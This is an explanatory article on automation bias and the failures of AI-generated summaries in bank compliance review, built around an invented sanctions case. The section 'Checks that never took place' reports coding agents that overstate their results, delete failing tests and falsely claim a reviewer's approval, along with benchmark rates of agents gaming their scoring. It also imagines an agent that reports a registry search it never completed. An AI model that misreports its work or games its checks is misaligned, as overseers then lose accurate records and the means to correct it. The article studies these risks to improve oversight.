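# Over-reliance on AI-generated summaries in compliance review, and the controls that keep human judgement independent

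## What does a compliance reviewer do, and where do AI-generated summaries enter the work?

Banks have a legal duty to know who their customers are and to refuse or report business that looks like money laundering, sanctions evasion or corruption. Other firms have some of the same duties: an exporter may not sell to a company under sanctions, and a manufacturer can face prosecution when its sales agent abroad pays bribes. Compliance reviewers check customers, payments and business partners to make sure the firm meets these duties. Software screens them first, and reviewers examine what it flags. Language models now write some of what reviewers read, condensing case files that may run to hundreds of pages into a few paragraphs. These summaries save time, but they also let a reviewer approve a case without looking at the evidence. When that happens often, the human check in the firm's procedures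 gives it little protection.

Compliance reviewers do several kinds of work. Customer due diligence, which banks usually call "know your customer" or KYC, means collecting and judging evidence about a customer. Under the international standard, as summarised in *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025), the bank verifies the customer's identity, identifies the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company) and establishes the purpose of the relationship. Third-party due diligence applies similar checks to suppliers, agents and distributors, mainly because of the risk of bribery. Sanctions screening compares names and payments with official lists of people and entities that the law restricts dealings with. Adverse news searches look for press reports that tie a customer or partner to crime. Transaction monitoring looks for suspicious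 patterns in payments. If an investigation finds no innocent explanation for a pattern, the bank reports the suspicious activity to a public body, the national financial intelligence unit.

### One alert, from the software to the record

In an invented case, a small trading company applies for a business account. The bank's screening software compares the names of the company's directors and shareholders with the sanctions lists, and one shareholder's name matches that of a listed person. The software raises an alert, which is a possible match or suspicious pattern that someone has to examine.

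Most alerts are false matches. Many people share a name, and spellings vary when names are converted between alphabets, so banks set the software to match loosely and accept the extra false matches. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes the same problem in transaction monitoring, where rules produce large numbers of alerts that rarely lead to a case or a report but still take up an analyst's time. A reviewer who has already closed forty false matches that day has good statistical grounds for expecting the next alert to be false too.

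The alert goes to a first reviewer, usually a junior or mid-level analyst, who checks whether the match is real and whether the evidence in the file explains the alert. If it does not, the analyst works out what is missing. Dominic Suszek, head of the compliance vendor Global RADAR, describes the manual process in *$3 Billion and 28 Days*, a May 2026 podcast from The Compliance Coffee Break. The analyst opens the customer file, reads the identity documents, checks the sanctions hit, reviews the papers showing where the money comes from and settles on a risk rating. Suszek says this takes about 30 minutes per customer in a small bank. The analyst then clears the alert (closes it as harmless) or escalates it (passes it on for deeper investigation). Torres and colleagues add a middle outcome, in which the bank keeps the customer under watch.

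In the invented case, the shareholder's passport gives 1973 as the year of birth, and the sanctions list gives 1961 for the listed person. This suggests that the shareholder is a different person with the same name, and an analyst who stopped there would clear the alert. But a company registry extract on page 83 of the 140-page file shows that the shareholder received the shares from a company belonging to the listed person, one week before that person was added to the list.

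Because of the extract, the reviewer now has to decide whether the listed person still owns or controls part of the applicant through somebody else, perhaps a relative with the same family name. The birth years help show whether the shareholder is the listed person, but they don't answer this question. People who expect sanctions do move assets into other hands beforehand, but the sale may also have been genuine. The bank can't tell from the file, so the right decision is to escalate and ask who paid for the shares and how much.

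In a two-person approval, the first reviewer, or preparer, assembles the case and proposes a decision, which then goes to a second person, the approver, to accept or reject (banks also call them "maker" and "checker"). This applies segregation of duties, a control under which no single actor may both carry out a step and approve it. The approver has to judge whether the evidence supports the preparer's conclusion and whether the preparer looked for the right evidence. The second judgement is harder, because an approver who reads only the preparer's write-up sees only the evidence the preparer thought worth mentioning. Many firms let one analyst clear an obvious false match without an approver and have a colleague sample the closed alerts later.

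After the approval, the bank opens the account, asks the company for more documents, or hands the case to investigators, who work out whether the facts call for a report of suspicious activity. Someone also records what the reviewers looked at, what they concluded, who decided and why. Torres and colleagues point out that regulators increasingly expect a traceable record for alerts that a firm closes as well as for those it escalates. In the shareholder case, a record reading "dates of birth differ, false match" would look complete to anyone who had not read page 83.

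### A summary, a recommendation, or a closed alert

Now suppose a language model reads the file first and summarises it. The summary includes the match between the shareholder's name and a listed person's, and the two birth years, 1973 in the passport and 1961 on the list. These details are correct, but the share transfer is missing. Omission is one of several ways a summary can go wrong, and probably the hardest to notice from the summary alone. How much damage it does depends on what the firm uses the software to do.

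When the AI provides a summary without a recommendation, the reviewer reads a condensed file and draws the conclusion. The reviewer may still wonder how the shareholder acquired the shares and investigate, but the summary contains nothing to prompt that question. The choice of facts also favours one conclusion. A summary that consists of two conflicting birth years is close to a recommendation, even if it isn't labelled as one.

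When a summary includes a recommendation, it ends with something like "likely false match, clear". The analyst then agrees or disagrees with a conclusion instead of reaching one, and disagreeing takes more work because the analyst has to explain in the record why the tool was wrong.

The third arrangement uses an AI agent, a language model that can operate tools and take actions in the firm's systems. The agent reads the file, decides that the match is false and closes the alert itself. No person looks at the shareholder case unless it falls into a sample that someone checks afterwards. This also raises the question of who or what approved the closure, particularly if another agent with the same model does the approving.

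The first two arrangements depend on the reviewer's independent judgement, a conclusion based on the evidence that could have differed from the tool's. Automation bias threatens this independence. It is the tendency to follow an automated output and to discount, or never seek, evidence against it. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors and omission errors. In a commission error, the reviewer follows wrong advice, as when the analyst clears a case because the summary recommends "clear". In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem that the tool did not flag, as when the analyst gets no recommendation, sees nothing about a transfer and never turns to page 83. The shareholder case can produce either error, depending on whether the summary includes a recommendation.

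### What one bank's deployment measured

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses a system of roughly this kind to find money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and quickly pass them on. Its staff describe the system in unusual detail in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). First, a statistical model built from decision trees uses 280 features, such as the ratio of money in to money out over the past week, to score each customer. A second program then calculates how much each feature raised or lowered the score. Finally, a language model turns the ten features with the largest effect into a short narrative of red flags for the analyst. The bank scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which its analysts can investigate about 100.

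Three full-time analysts used the system for one month. They confirmed 89% of alerts as real mules, against 61% under the old rules, and the monthly number of alerts rose from 211 to 302. Confirmed cases therefore rose from about 129 a month to about 269. Most of this gain probably came from the scoring model, which chooses the alerts, but the comparison can't confirm that because it sets the old rules against the complete new system. Analysts also used an earlier version that had the new scores without the narratives, but Zhang and colleagues give no separate confirmation rate for it.

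There is much less evidence on the narratives themselves. Analysts said in feedback sessions that the text made triage less mentally demanding and let them judge quickly whether a prediction was plausible before committing to a full investigation. The earlier version showed charts of how much each feature contributed to the score, which analysts found slow to interpret. The bank also ran a small test in which evaluators scored three language models' narratives for 20 alerts from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced each one. The model that OCBC put into production averaged 4.20 for factual accuracy and 2.90 for completeness, meaning coverage of the signals an analyst would expect to see. A rival model scored higher for completeness (3.30) but made more factual errors and took more than three times as long.

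The test provides some measure of accuracy, but the sample is very small and the weak spot is the one that matters in the shareholder case. All 20 alerts also involved confirmed mules, so the test doesn't show how the narratives read when the customer is innocent, which is when a persuasive list of red flags could do harm. In production, the model is prompted for suspicious patterns that explain the customer's risk score, so analysts have to make the case against suspicion themselves.

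Nobody measured whether the narratives changed the analysts' decisions. An alert counts as correct when an analyst confirms it, and the analysts could see the narrative when they decided. If the narratives made them more likely to confirm alerts, the headline figure of 89% would rise without the bank catching any more mules. There is no sign that this happened on any scale, and about nine in ten of the scoring model's flags were correct when checked against earlier labelled cases, but the study's design could not have detected such an effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the narratives may influence analysts' judgement. OCBC leaves every final decision to an analyst and has staff review the narratives periodically.

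### How widely firms use these tools

Surveys of AI use in compliance give quite different results, largely because they count different things. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 52% of responding financial firms were piloting or using AI for anti-money-laundering and customer checks. That figure covers AI of any kind, including statistical models that score payments and write no text. Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025), a survey of 125 banks co-branded with the vendor Hawk, reports techniques separately. It found that 44% of the banks used generative AI, which includes language models, for sanctions screening, and 35% used it for case investigations. It also found that 21% used AI agents in investigations.

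Much of the AI counted as "in use" is still experimental. Nearly half of the Chartis respondents said their bank was testing or piloting AI in general, and only 22% described it as operational or in use at scale. In *AI Use in Financial Services Compliance and Operations Is Widespread But Shallow* (2026), by the compliance adviser ACA Group, 84% of financial firms reported using AI somewhere, but fewer than one in five compliance functions had deployed it in practice. A reasonable guess is that a third to a half of banks have tried language models in compliance review and that far fewer rely on them every day. The survey percentages also count each firm equally, whether it summarises ten files a week or ten thousand.

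The products have become much easier to adopt in 2026. On 5 May, the AI company Anthropic released ten agent templates for financial firms, including one for customer screening (Quartz, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*, this "KYC screener" assembles the file on a company, reviews the source documents and packages escalations for compliance staff. It can run beside an analyst on the desktop or by itself, for instance on a nightly schedule. Anthropic states that users review and approve the work in both modes. These reviews are rather different, because an analyst working beside the tool may already have opened some of the source documents, while one who finds a queue of finished files in the morning has seen none of them.

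An instruction file from Anthropic's public repository, listed in a software registry as Tessl's *kyc-rules*, combines a summary with a recommendation. The model applies the bank's own rules to the applicant and produces a risk rating, a list of missing documents, the outcome of every rule and a proposed disposition (clear, request documents, escalate, or recommend declining). According to the file, the skill "never approves" and leaves that to a human reviewer. Any sanctions hit leads to escalation, so the shareholder case would reach a person if the bank counted the name match as a hit. But the rules run on a structured record that an earlier step extracts from the documents. If that step dropped the share transfer, no rule could apply to it, and the reviewer would receive an escalation about a name match with two birth years.

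Anthropic's deployment guide, *Claude for the financial industry*, suggests KYC file review as a suitable pilot task and warns against starting with novel or high-stakes work. It proposes measuring success by time saved and by how often users keep the model's draft without a meaningful rewrite. The second measure is sensible for a pitch book, but in compliance review a high score could mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody is checking them.

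Some vendors go further and sell agents that resolve alerts. Castellum.AI launched one in September 2026. *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%* (Cross, 2026) reports the company's claim that the agent resolves up to 95% of alerts from sanctions lists, adverse news and lists of politically exposed persons (people in prominent public posts, who carry a higher risk of corruption), and cuts review time by 83%. Neither figure measures how often the agent is wrong. Since most alerts are false, a tool could close 95% of them and still close some that were real.

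First National Bank of Omaha uses one AI agent for enhanced due diligence, the deeper checks that banks make on riskier customers, and another for sanctions alerts. *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, a case study by the vendor, Nasdaq Verafin, claims that the agents cut the time these tasks take by 50%. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, also reports that they halve research time, but attributes the figure to the bank, so it is hardly independent confirmation. In the case study, David Dawson, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer, says he wanted the agents because investigators who gather information by hand begin from different starting points. Uniform starting points should make the work more consistent, but if the agent misses a document, every investigator who relies on its output begins without it.

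Banks don't seem to rank over-reliance high among their worries about generative AI. When Chartis Research asked about the greatest risks, 61% ranked invented or inaccurate output first, while 74% left staff over-reliance on AI-generated content out of their top five. This ranking is odd, because where a reviewer signs off every case, an invented fact causes harm when the reviewer misses it. For AI agents, by contrast, 51% ranked job displacement and over-reliance on automation second, but the survey combined the two into one option, so it is impossible to tell which one respondents had in mind.

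## What can an AI-generated summary get wrong or leave out?

Most banks in the Chartis survey ranked invented or inaccurate output as the greatest risk of generative AI. A reviewer can see an invented sentence and ask where it came from, but other failures are harder to spot. A summary can leave out the one document that matters, or turn "the bank could not establish this" into "no concerns". Either error could lead a bank to clear the shareholder case when it should have escalated it and asked who paid for the shares.

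### Invented facts and confused people

Suppose the summary of the 140-page file includes the sentence "The shareholder bought the shares with savings from an earlier business," but nothing in the file supports it. Language models generate plausible text, and customer files often explain where the money came from, so a model may invent an explanation when a file has none. The bank should ask its customer where the money came from, but the invented sentence makes that question seem already answered.

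Google has measured errors of this kind in its security team, whose work is fairly similar to compliance review. A security analyst investigates an alert, logs evidence and hypotheses, some of which later turn out to be wrong, in a ticket, and closes the ticket with a summary that auditors and lawyers may rely on. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model several generations behind the current ones, summarise the tickets from 50 real incidents in 2022 and 2023. In the first experiment, 15 of the study's 18 analysts read tickets and compared the AI-generated summary of each with the one a colleague had written at the time, in random order.

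The analysts preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They faulted the AI-generated summary for imprecise or invented facts in 89 comparisons (42%), but found factual errors in the human summary in only 9 (4%). One AI-generated summary included a claim that a project owner was working to improve security, which was not in the ticket. In another, an internal codename for the incident appeared as the name of the malware. Someone who had not read the ticket would have had no reason to question either statement.

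These percentages count the analysts' comments, and several analysts judged the same incident, so they are not error rates per summary. They also exclude any error that an analyst noticed but didn't mention. In a second experiment, which measured errors more directly, analysts edited 75 AI-generated drafts into finished summaries and reported correcting at least a few factual errors in 44 of them (59%). Current models would probably do better, but it is hard to say by how much.

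In sanctions screening, a model can also merge two people with the same name, such as the listed person and the shareholder in this file. If it attributes the listed person's press coverage to the shareholder, an innocent applicant may look like a sanctions target. That is unfair and wastes time, but it does lead to an investigation. Hiding the listed person's involvement is more dangerous for the bank. According to the registry extract, a company belonging to the listed person transferred the shares to the shareholder. A summary that treats the two as one person might read "the shareholder moved the shares out of a holding company", which sounds routine and omits the listed person.

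Google's analysts found milder errors about people's identities and roles. One draft described contractors as employees and indicated that investigators had identified one of two affected users, when they had identified neither. Another credited a support engineer with the security analyst's advice. Summaries of compliance files are probably more prone to such errors, since a file may include several relatives, companies with similar names, and different spellings of each name.

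### Misread scans

Passports and registry extracts often reach a bank as scans or photographs, so the software has to read the image before summarising it, and it can misread a digit. If the model misread the year on page 83, the share transfer could appear to have happened a year and a week before the sanctions listing instead of one week before, and would look much less like an attempt to get assets out of reach.

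*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably models handle simple tasks, including reading images. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure: how often a model would get a whole group right, with four tries at each variant and no errors in any of the 16 answers. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were 6.6 percentage points apart on a single try and 29.4 points apart on the stricter measure, partly because Opus refused some harmless questions.

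*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ranges from reading text to tracking objects, found that AI models were consistently weak on tasks that people find easy. Reading text in images was among the models' weakest skills and among the easiest for people. A language model that classified the wrong answers estimated that 73% were due to errors in visual perception. Extra reasoning time, which helps a lot with arithmetic and logic, did little for vision. When the researchers cut one Gemini model's reasoning effort from high to low, its reliability fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only 3.1 on vision. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer had a count off by one or a single wrong element, and an error that small is easy to overlook in a date of birth.

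A bank should not expect the same error rates on its own files, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, and many of their images are cluttered scenes, which are harder to read than a clean scan of a typed page. Banks can also use dedicated text-recognition software. But errors still accumulate across documents. If a model reads each document correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every document in a 40-document file right only about two times in three. A pilot that runs each test file once and reports average accuracy per document would not show this.

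Running the model a second time can catch only some errors. About half of the shortfall in Kelly and colleagues' strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right. A repeat run can expose an intermittent error because the two answers differ. If the model misreads the date on page 83 the same way each time, the two summaries will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

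### What the summary leaves out

In the earlier version of the shareholder case, every fact in the summary was correct, but the share transfer was missing. I expect this kind of omission to be the most damaging failure in practice, because nothing in the summary points to page 83.

A reviewer can check an invented sentence by looking for its source, but can notice a missing document only if they already know the file, or know that a file like this should explain how the shareholder got the shares. Citations don't solve this, because a summary that omits a document has no sentence to attach the citation to. Automated checks that compare each claim in a summary with the source also miss omissions, and would pass both birth years. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes detecting omissions by starting from the source document instead.

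A detail can be lost at several points. The software may never pass page 83 to the model, because the scan is unreadable or a search step ranks the page as irrelevant. The model may process the page but treat it as minor. The firm's own instructions may also exclude the detail. The prompt in Google's study asked for two or three sentences and told the model to avoid technical words and dates. A bank that used the same prompt would lose the date that makes the share transfer suspicious, even with a perfect model.

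An experiment with academic literature reviews shows how much a model's output depends on the documents it works from. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, started from 280 papers on food systems. They had a language model write one review from papers it had selected itself and another, with the same prompt, from papers the researchers had selected. The two selections overlapped by only about 20%. Without being asked for either approach, the model wrote a mainstream, politically neutral review from its own selection and a critical review, attentive to power, from the researchers' selection.

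Both reviews looked competent at first glance. Lahlou and colleagues noticed what was missing because they knew the field, and they point out that this knowledge comes from the reading the AI was supposed to replace. They think careful prompting can address the other weaknesses they found, such as a model's tendency to follow the user's lead, but not this one. The study is qualitative and covers one topic, so the 20% figure doesn't apply directly to a bank. The same problem should arise there, though, because a summary of a customer file also depends on which documents the software selects.

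In Google's first experiment, the analysts complained of missing details in 73 of the 211 comparisons (35%). The rate ranged from 10 of 43 for cloud intrusions to 26 of 42 for malware. One AI-generated summary of an exposed credential didn't mention that investigators had found no evidence of anyone using it. Whether anyone used the credential largely determines how serious the incident was.

A bank can't assume that its analysts' own write-ups are complete either. In 87 comparisons (41%), the analysts credited the AI-generated summary with relevant detail, in many cases because the human one lacked it. But an analyst who has read the file may remember page 83 when the approver asks how the shareholder acquired the shares, and one who has read only the summary can't.

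### Lost qualifications, lost sources and a reassuring tone

A summary can also include the right evidence but misrepresent how much it proves. For example, an analyst's note might read "no adverse news found in English-language sources since 2021", which the summary shortens to "no adverse news". If the shareholder does business mainly in another language, the original note provides little reassurance, but the shortened version suggests a clean record.

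Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this kind of broadening in summaries of scientific research by comparing language models' summaries of abstracts and full articles with the original texts and with experts' digests. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reports that Peters and Chin-Yee found the models tended to exaggerate claims and overgeneralise. The comparison with compliance is reasonable because a finding in either field depends on its conditions, such as which patients a trial included, or which databases an analyst searched and for what period.

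Newer models have not entirely closed the gap with human writers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared summaries by people with summaries by GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models on five datasets. For all five, human evaluators' scores for faithfulness to the source and for informativeness differed significantly between the human and AI-generated summaries. Statistical significance does not measure how large the differences were, however, and the comparison did not score overgeneralisation separately, so it doesn't show whether newer models overgeneralise less.

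*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which includes an experiment on 19 models, argues that alignment training can lead a model to override what a document claims without telling the user. Alignment training is the stage of development that teaches a model how to behave. The equivalent in compliance might be a model that softens a bribery allegation in a news article because the allegation is unproven. The reviewer needs to know that someone made the allegation, whether or not it is true.

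Summaries often omit both the source of a claim and any doubt about it. For example, a file might contain a letter in which the applicant's accountant states that the shareholder paid from personal funds, with a bank employee's note beside it that reads "no bank statement provided". If the summary reads only "the shareholder paid from personal funds", it presents an unsupported assertion by the applicant's own adviser as fact, and the reviewer no longer has a reason to ask for the statement. In a similar case at Google, a draft reported that the team had closed a ticket because no action was needed, but the closing note gave the reason as a lack of supporting data.

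A summary's tone can mislead even when it keeps every fact. "Established family business with a minor name match, readily explained by date of birth" contains little that a reviewer could call false, but it presents the case as routine. *Faithful by Design* (2026) examined AI-generated summaries of clinical trials for selective reporting. One annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs from 1 to 3, where 3 meant fully faithful. Selective reporting averaged 2.71, which the paper interprets as a sign that models tended to present results favourably. The slant looks mild at most, because the score is close to the maximum and comes from only one annotator. Unsupported claims were a much bigger problem, averaging 1.55.

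A summary can also overstate risk. Google's analysts objected to one that overstated the importance of a compromised machine, and OCBC prompts its model to look for suspicious patterns. Whether a summary overstates or understates risk probably depends on the instructions and the material as much as on the model, so a bank that asks for "the reasons this alert is likely to be false" can expect to get such reasons.

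### Checks that never took place

Suppose an AI agent has access to the company registry as well as the file, and is instructed to search for other companies linked to the shareholder. The registry's website times out, and the agent writes "registry search completed, no further links found". This invented fact is particularly harmful because a reviewer who believes it has no reason to run the search. It also leaves the bank with a false compliance record.

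The best evidence on false reports of this kind comes from programming, where agents also work in many steps and then report on their own work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to search records of real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success. The study found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted one it could not get to work. In other sessions, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

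"Severe" here means blatant and persistent, or with serious consequences, so these figures leave out milder exaggeration. The eighteenfold difference between the two collections also makes it risky to apply either figure elsewhere. A bank that processed 1,000 files a week would have about one severe case a week at the lower rate and 18 at the higher one. Programmers also have an advantage over compliance reviewers, because they can often run the code to see whether it works.

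The choice of model seems to matter a great deal. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In a compliance review, an agent might tick off a registry search it hasn't run in order to complete a checklist. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site East Money (东方财富网).

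| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

None of these figures describes compliance work, and they may be quite different on a bank's own tasks. But the range is so wide that a bank should want to know which model a vendor's product runs on, and whether the vendor can change it without notice. Knowing only the developer isn't enough, because Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

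A person or company under review may also submit documents containing text written to influence the model's summary, and models differ just as widely in how well they resist such text.

### Where AI-generated summaries hold up

The most favourable comparison comes from medicine. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) asked ten specialists to each write a short review of the evidence on one clinical question. Three language models, Sonnet (from Anthropic), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answered the same questions using a system that searched a medical database, discarded irrelevant papers, condensed each remaining abstract and combined the results. Each specialist then scored the four summaries for five of the other questions without knowing who had written them, which produced 200 assessments.

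Sonnet scored close to the specialists, averaging 9.12 out of 10 for correctness against their 9.14, and 8.40 for completeness against 8.86. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4o scored significantly lower than the specialists on all four measures (correctness, completeness, conciseness and usefulness), and Llama 3.1 did so on three. The evaluators still preferred the human summary in 26 of 50 cases, where chance would give about 12 or 13. With only ten questions, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between Sonnet and the specialists, and the gap in usefulness (7.34 against 8.14) was just short of significance.

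The result suggests that a good model can summarise well-organised material about as accurately as an expert. Medical abstracts are short and clearly written, and their authors have already picked out the main findings. The closest equivalent in a customer file is perhaps an adverse news search that returns 30 articles, and AI-generated summaries may do well there. But much of the file is very different, such as a registry extract on page 83 with no abstract to explain why it matters. The evaluators also had an average of 21.9 years' medical experience, which helped them to recognise a missing concept when they saw only the summary. A junior analyst reviewing an unfamiliar ownership structure has much less experience to draw on.

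Google's study also had encouraging results for summaries that a person and a model wrote together. Two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier experiments compared these joint summaries with the original human ones. They preferred the joint summary in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the original in 17 (11%). Some of this advantage may have nothing to do with AI, because analysts wrote the originals during real incidents, perhaps in a hurry, while the editors in the experiment could concentrate on the summary. The participants also wrote some new summaries from scratch, which would have made a fairer comparison, but the two judges did not assess those.

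Many compliance reviewers would also work differently from the editors, who had the full ticket and had to familiarise themselves with the incident before they could correct the draft. The editors changed a median of 27% of its text. Editing took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 for writing from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. Kramer and colleagues suspect that reading the ticket took up much of the time either way, and banks buy AI-generated summaries largely to save that reading.

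## Why do reviewers accept a wrong summary, and how often?

A compliance reviewer who works from the summary alone has much less information than Google's analysts, who had the full ticket when they corrected AI-generated drafts. No published experiment seems to measure how often compliance reviewers accept a wrong summary, so the evidence comes from studies of pathologists, military cadets, programmers and online workers who checked figures from company reports. In the experiments that reported how often people accepted the AI's errors, the rate ranged from 8% to 69%. Much of that variation is due to who was checking and what kind of error the AI made.

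### Why reviewers stop opening the file

Reviewers get little practice at catching errors when the tool rarely makes any. If one summary in 500 omits something that would change the decision, an analyst who handles 40 files a day will see one about every two and a half weeks. At 30 minutes per file, which is Dominic Suszek's figure for checking by hand at a small bank, finding it would take 250 hours. An analyst who accepts a wrong summary usually hears nothing more about it, while one who opens the file and finds that the summary was right has lost half an hour, so most people would check less after a few months.

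Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business also says in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that if nothing is ever wrong, "your brain will tune out." Some experimental evidence supports this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon shows that as AI systems become more reliable, it can get harder and more expensive for employers to motivate people to oversee them. For instance, a bonus for each error caught would be paid so rarely that it would hardly affect how people work from day to day.

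A more accurate tool can still make a bank safer, even if its reviewer becomes less alert. If a tool gets 20 summaries in 1,000 wrong and an alert reviewer catches 16 of them, 4 get through. If a better tool gets only 2 wrong and a bored reviewer catches one in five, an average of 1.6 get through. But the reviewer now catches an average of 0.4 errors per 1,000 files instead of 16, so the bank would be wrong to keep describing this person as its main safeguard when its safety comes mostly from the tool's accuracy.

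Reviewers may also lose, or never develop, the skill to spot a wrong summary. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and asks when that lawyer would stop noticing a strategic omission. Similarly, an analyst who has never worked through a registry extract without help may not see the significance of a share transfer one week before a sanctions listing.

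A second cause is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. In the shareholder case, the reviewer first reads about two different birth years. If they then open the file, they will probably look for evidence of the shareholder's identity and may not think to ask who controls the shares.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured anchoring in 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI model's prediction on the screen. In a statistical model of the second estimates, a person's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44, so the AI influenced the experts nearly as much as their own earlier judgement did. Some of this influence is sensible,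 since the average of two imperfect estimates is often better than either. But the participants also moved towards the prediction when it was poor, although less strongly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper, notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, which is why some firms might ask reviewers to decide first.

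Reviewers also accept wrong summaries because disagreeing takes effort. An analyst who disagrees has to open the file and write a justification. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a mild version of this with 2,784 online workers in the United States. The workers saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that the researchers had chosen but presented as extracted by an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. Half of the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The second group objected less often and accepted more wrong figures, even though the extra work was only finding a number in a table on the same screen. Objecting takes much more work when the file is 140 pages long.

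Firms are under commercial pressure to leave out checking time when they calculate the savings from AI. Hall gives the example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, after which a person spends 11 hours verifying them. A bank that insisted on full verification would lose the savings that justified buying the agent.

Fluent writing makes checking seem less necessary. Experienced reviewers judge a colleague's note partly by its form, because a muddled or hurried note often reflects muddled or hurried work. Leigh Coney, a consultant whose paper American Banker quotes, argues that a sensible structure, a plausible conclusion and a professional tone lead experts to accept an output without deeper analysis. The form of a language model's summary is a poor guide to the work behind it, because the summary looks equally tidy whether a registry search succeeded or timed out.

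A field experiment with entries to a social impact competition run through MIT Solve supports the idea that well-written reasons persuade more than they inform. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that evaluators made better decisions with AI recommendations that came without reasons than when they worked alone. Adding written explanations made them more likely to follow the AI and less likely to challenge it when it was wrong, without improving their decisions. Judging competition entries is a much less strictly defined task than checking a sanctions match, so the effect could be smaller in compliance. The result is still awkward for banks, because they want written reasons for the audit record and reviewers read those same reasons before deciding.

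Time targets strengthen several of these effects. A 10-second countdown ran on the screen for half of the pathology estimates. With it, the weight of the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown is a poor imitation of a heavy caseload. Compliance teams usually work under a daily quota, which may do more harm because an analyst can save time by not opening the file at all. Elaine Duffus of the compliance software company Wolters Kluwer told American Banker that people with incentives to speed through a process will probably "defer to the AI and say it looks good."

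Finally, reviewers may assume that someone else will check. The preparer knows that an approver will look at the case, and the approver knows that a preparer already has, though both may have read the same summary. This cause has less evidence behind it than the others. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on whether working with AI affects people's sense of agency and responsibility, but that research doesn't test a two-person approval. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that performance incentives and sign-off by superiors can make it rational to rely on the tool. That seems right for a junior analyst, who can cite the tool's recommendation if a case cleared on its advice goes wrong, but is at fault for the delay after escalating against the recommendation and finding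 nothing.

### How a shift in caution can look like better performance

These causes can damage a review by making the reviewer worse at telling true matches from false ones, or by making them demand more evidence before escalating anything. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes these two effects.

The theory treats each alert as having some strength of evidence. False matches tend to have weak evidence and true matches strong evidence, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer escalates an alert when the evidence exceeds a personal threshold. Let H be the share of true matches that the reviewer escalates and F the share of false matches that the reviewer escalates. Then:

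d' = z(H) - z(F)

c = -½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about -1. The first formula gives d', which measures how well the reviewer can tell the two groups apart, from 0 for guessing to higher values for better discrimination. The second gives c, the reviewer's threshold for escalating, which is negative when the reviewer escalates readily and positive when the reviewer wants stronger evidence first.

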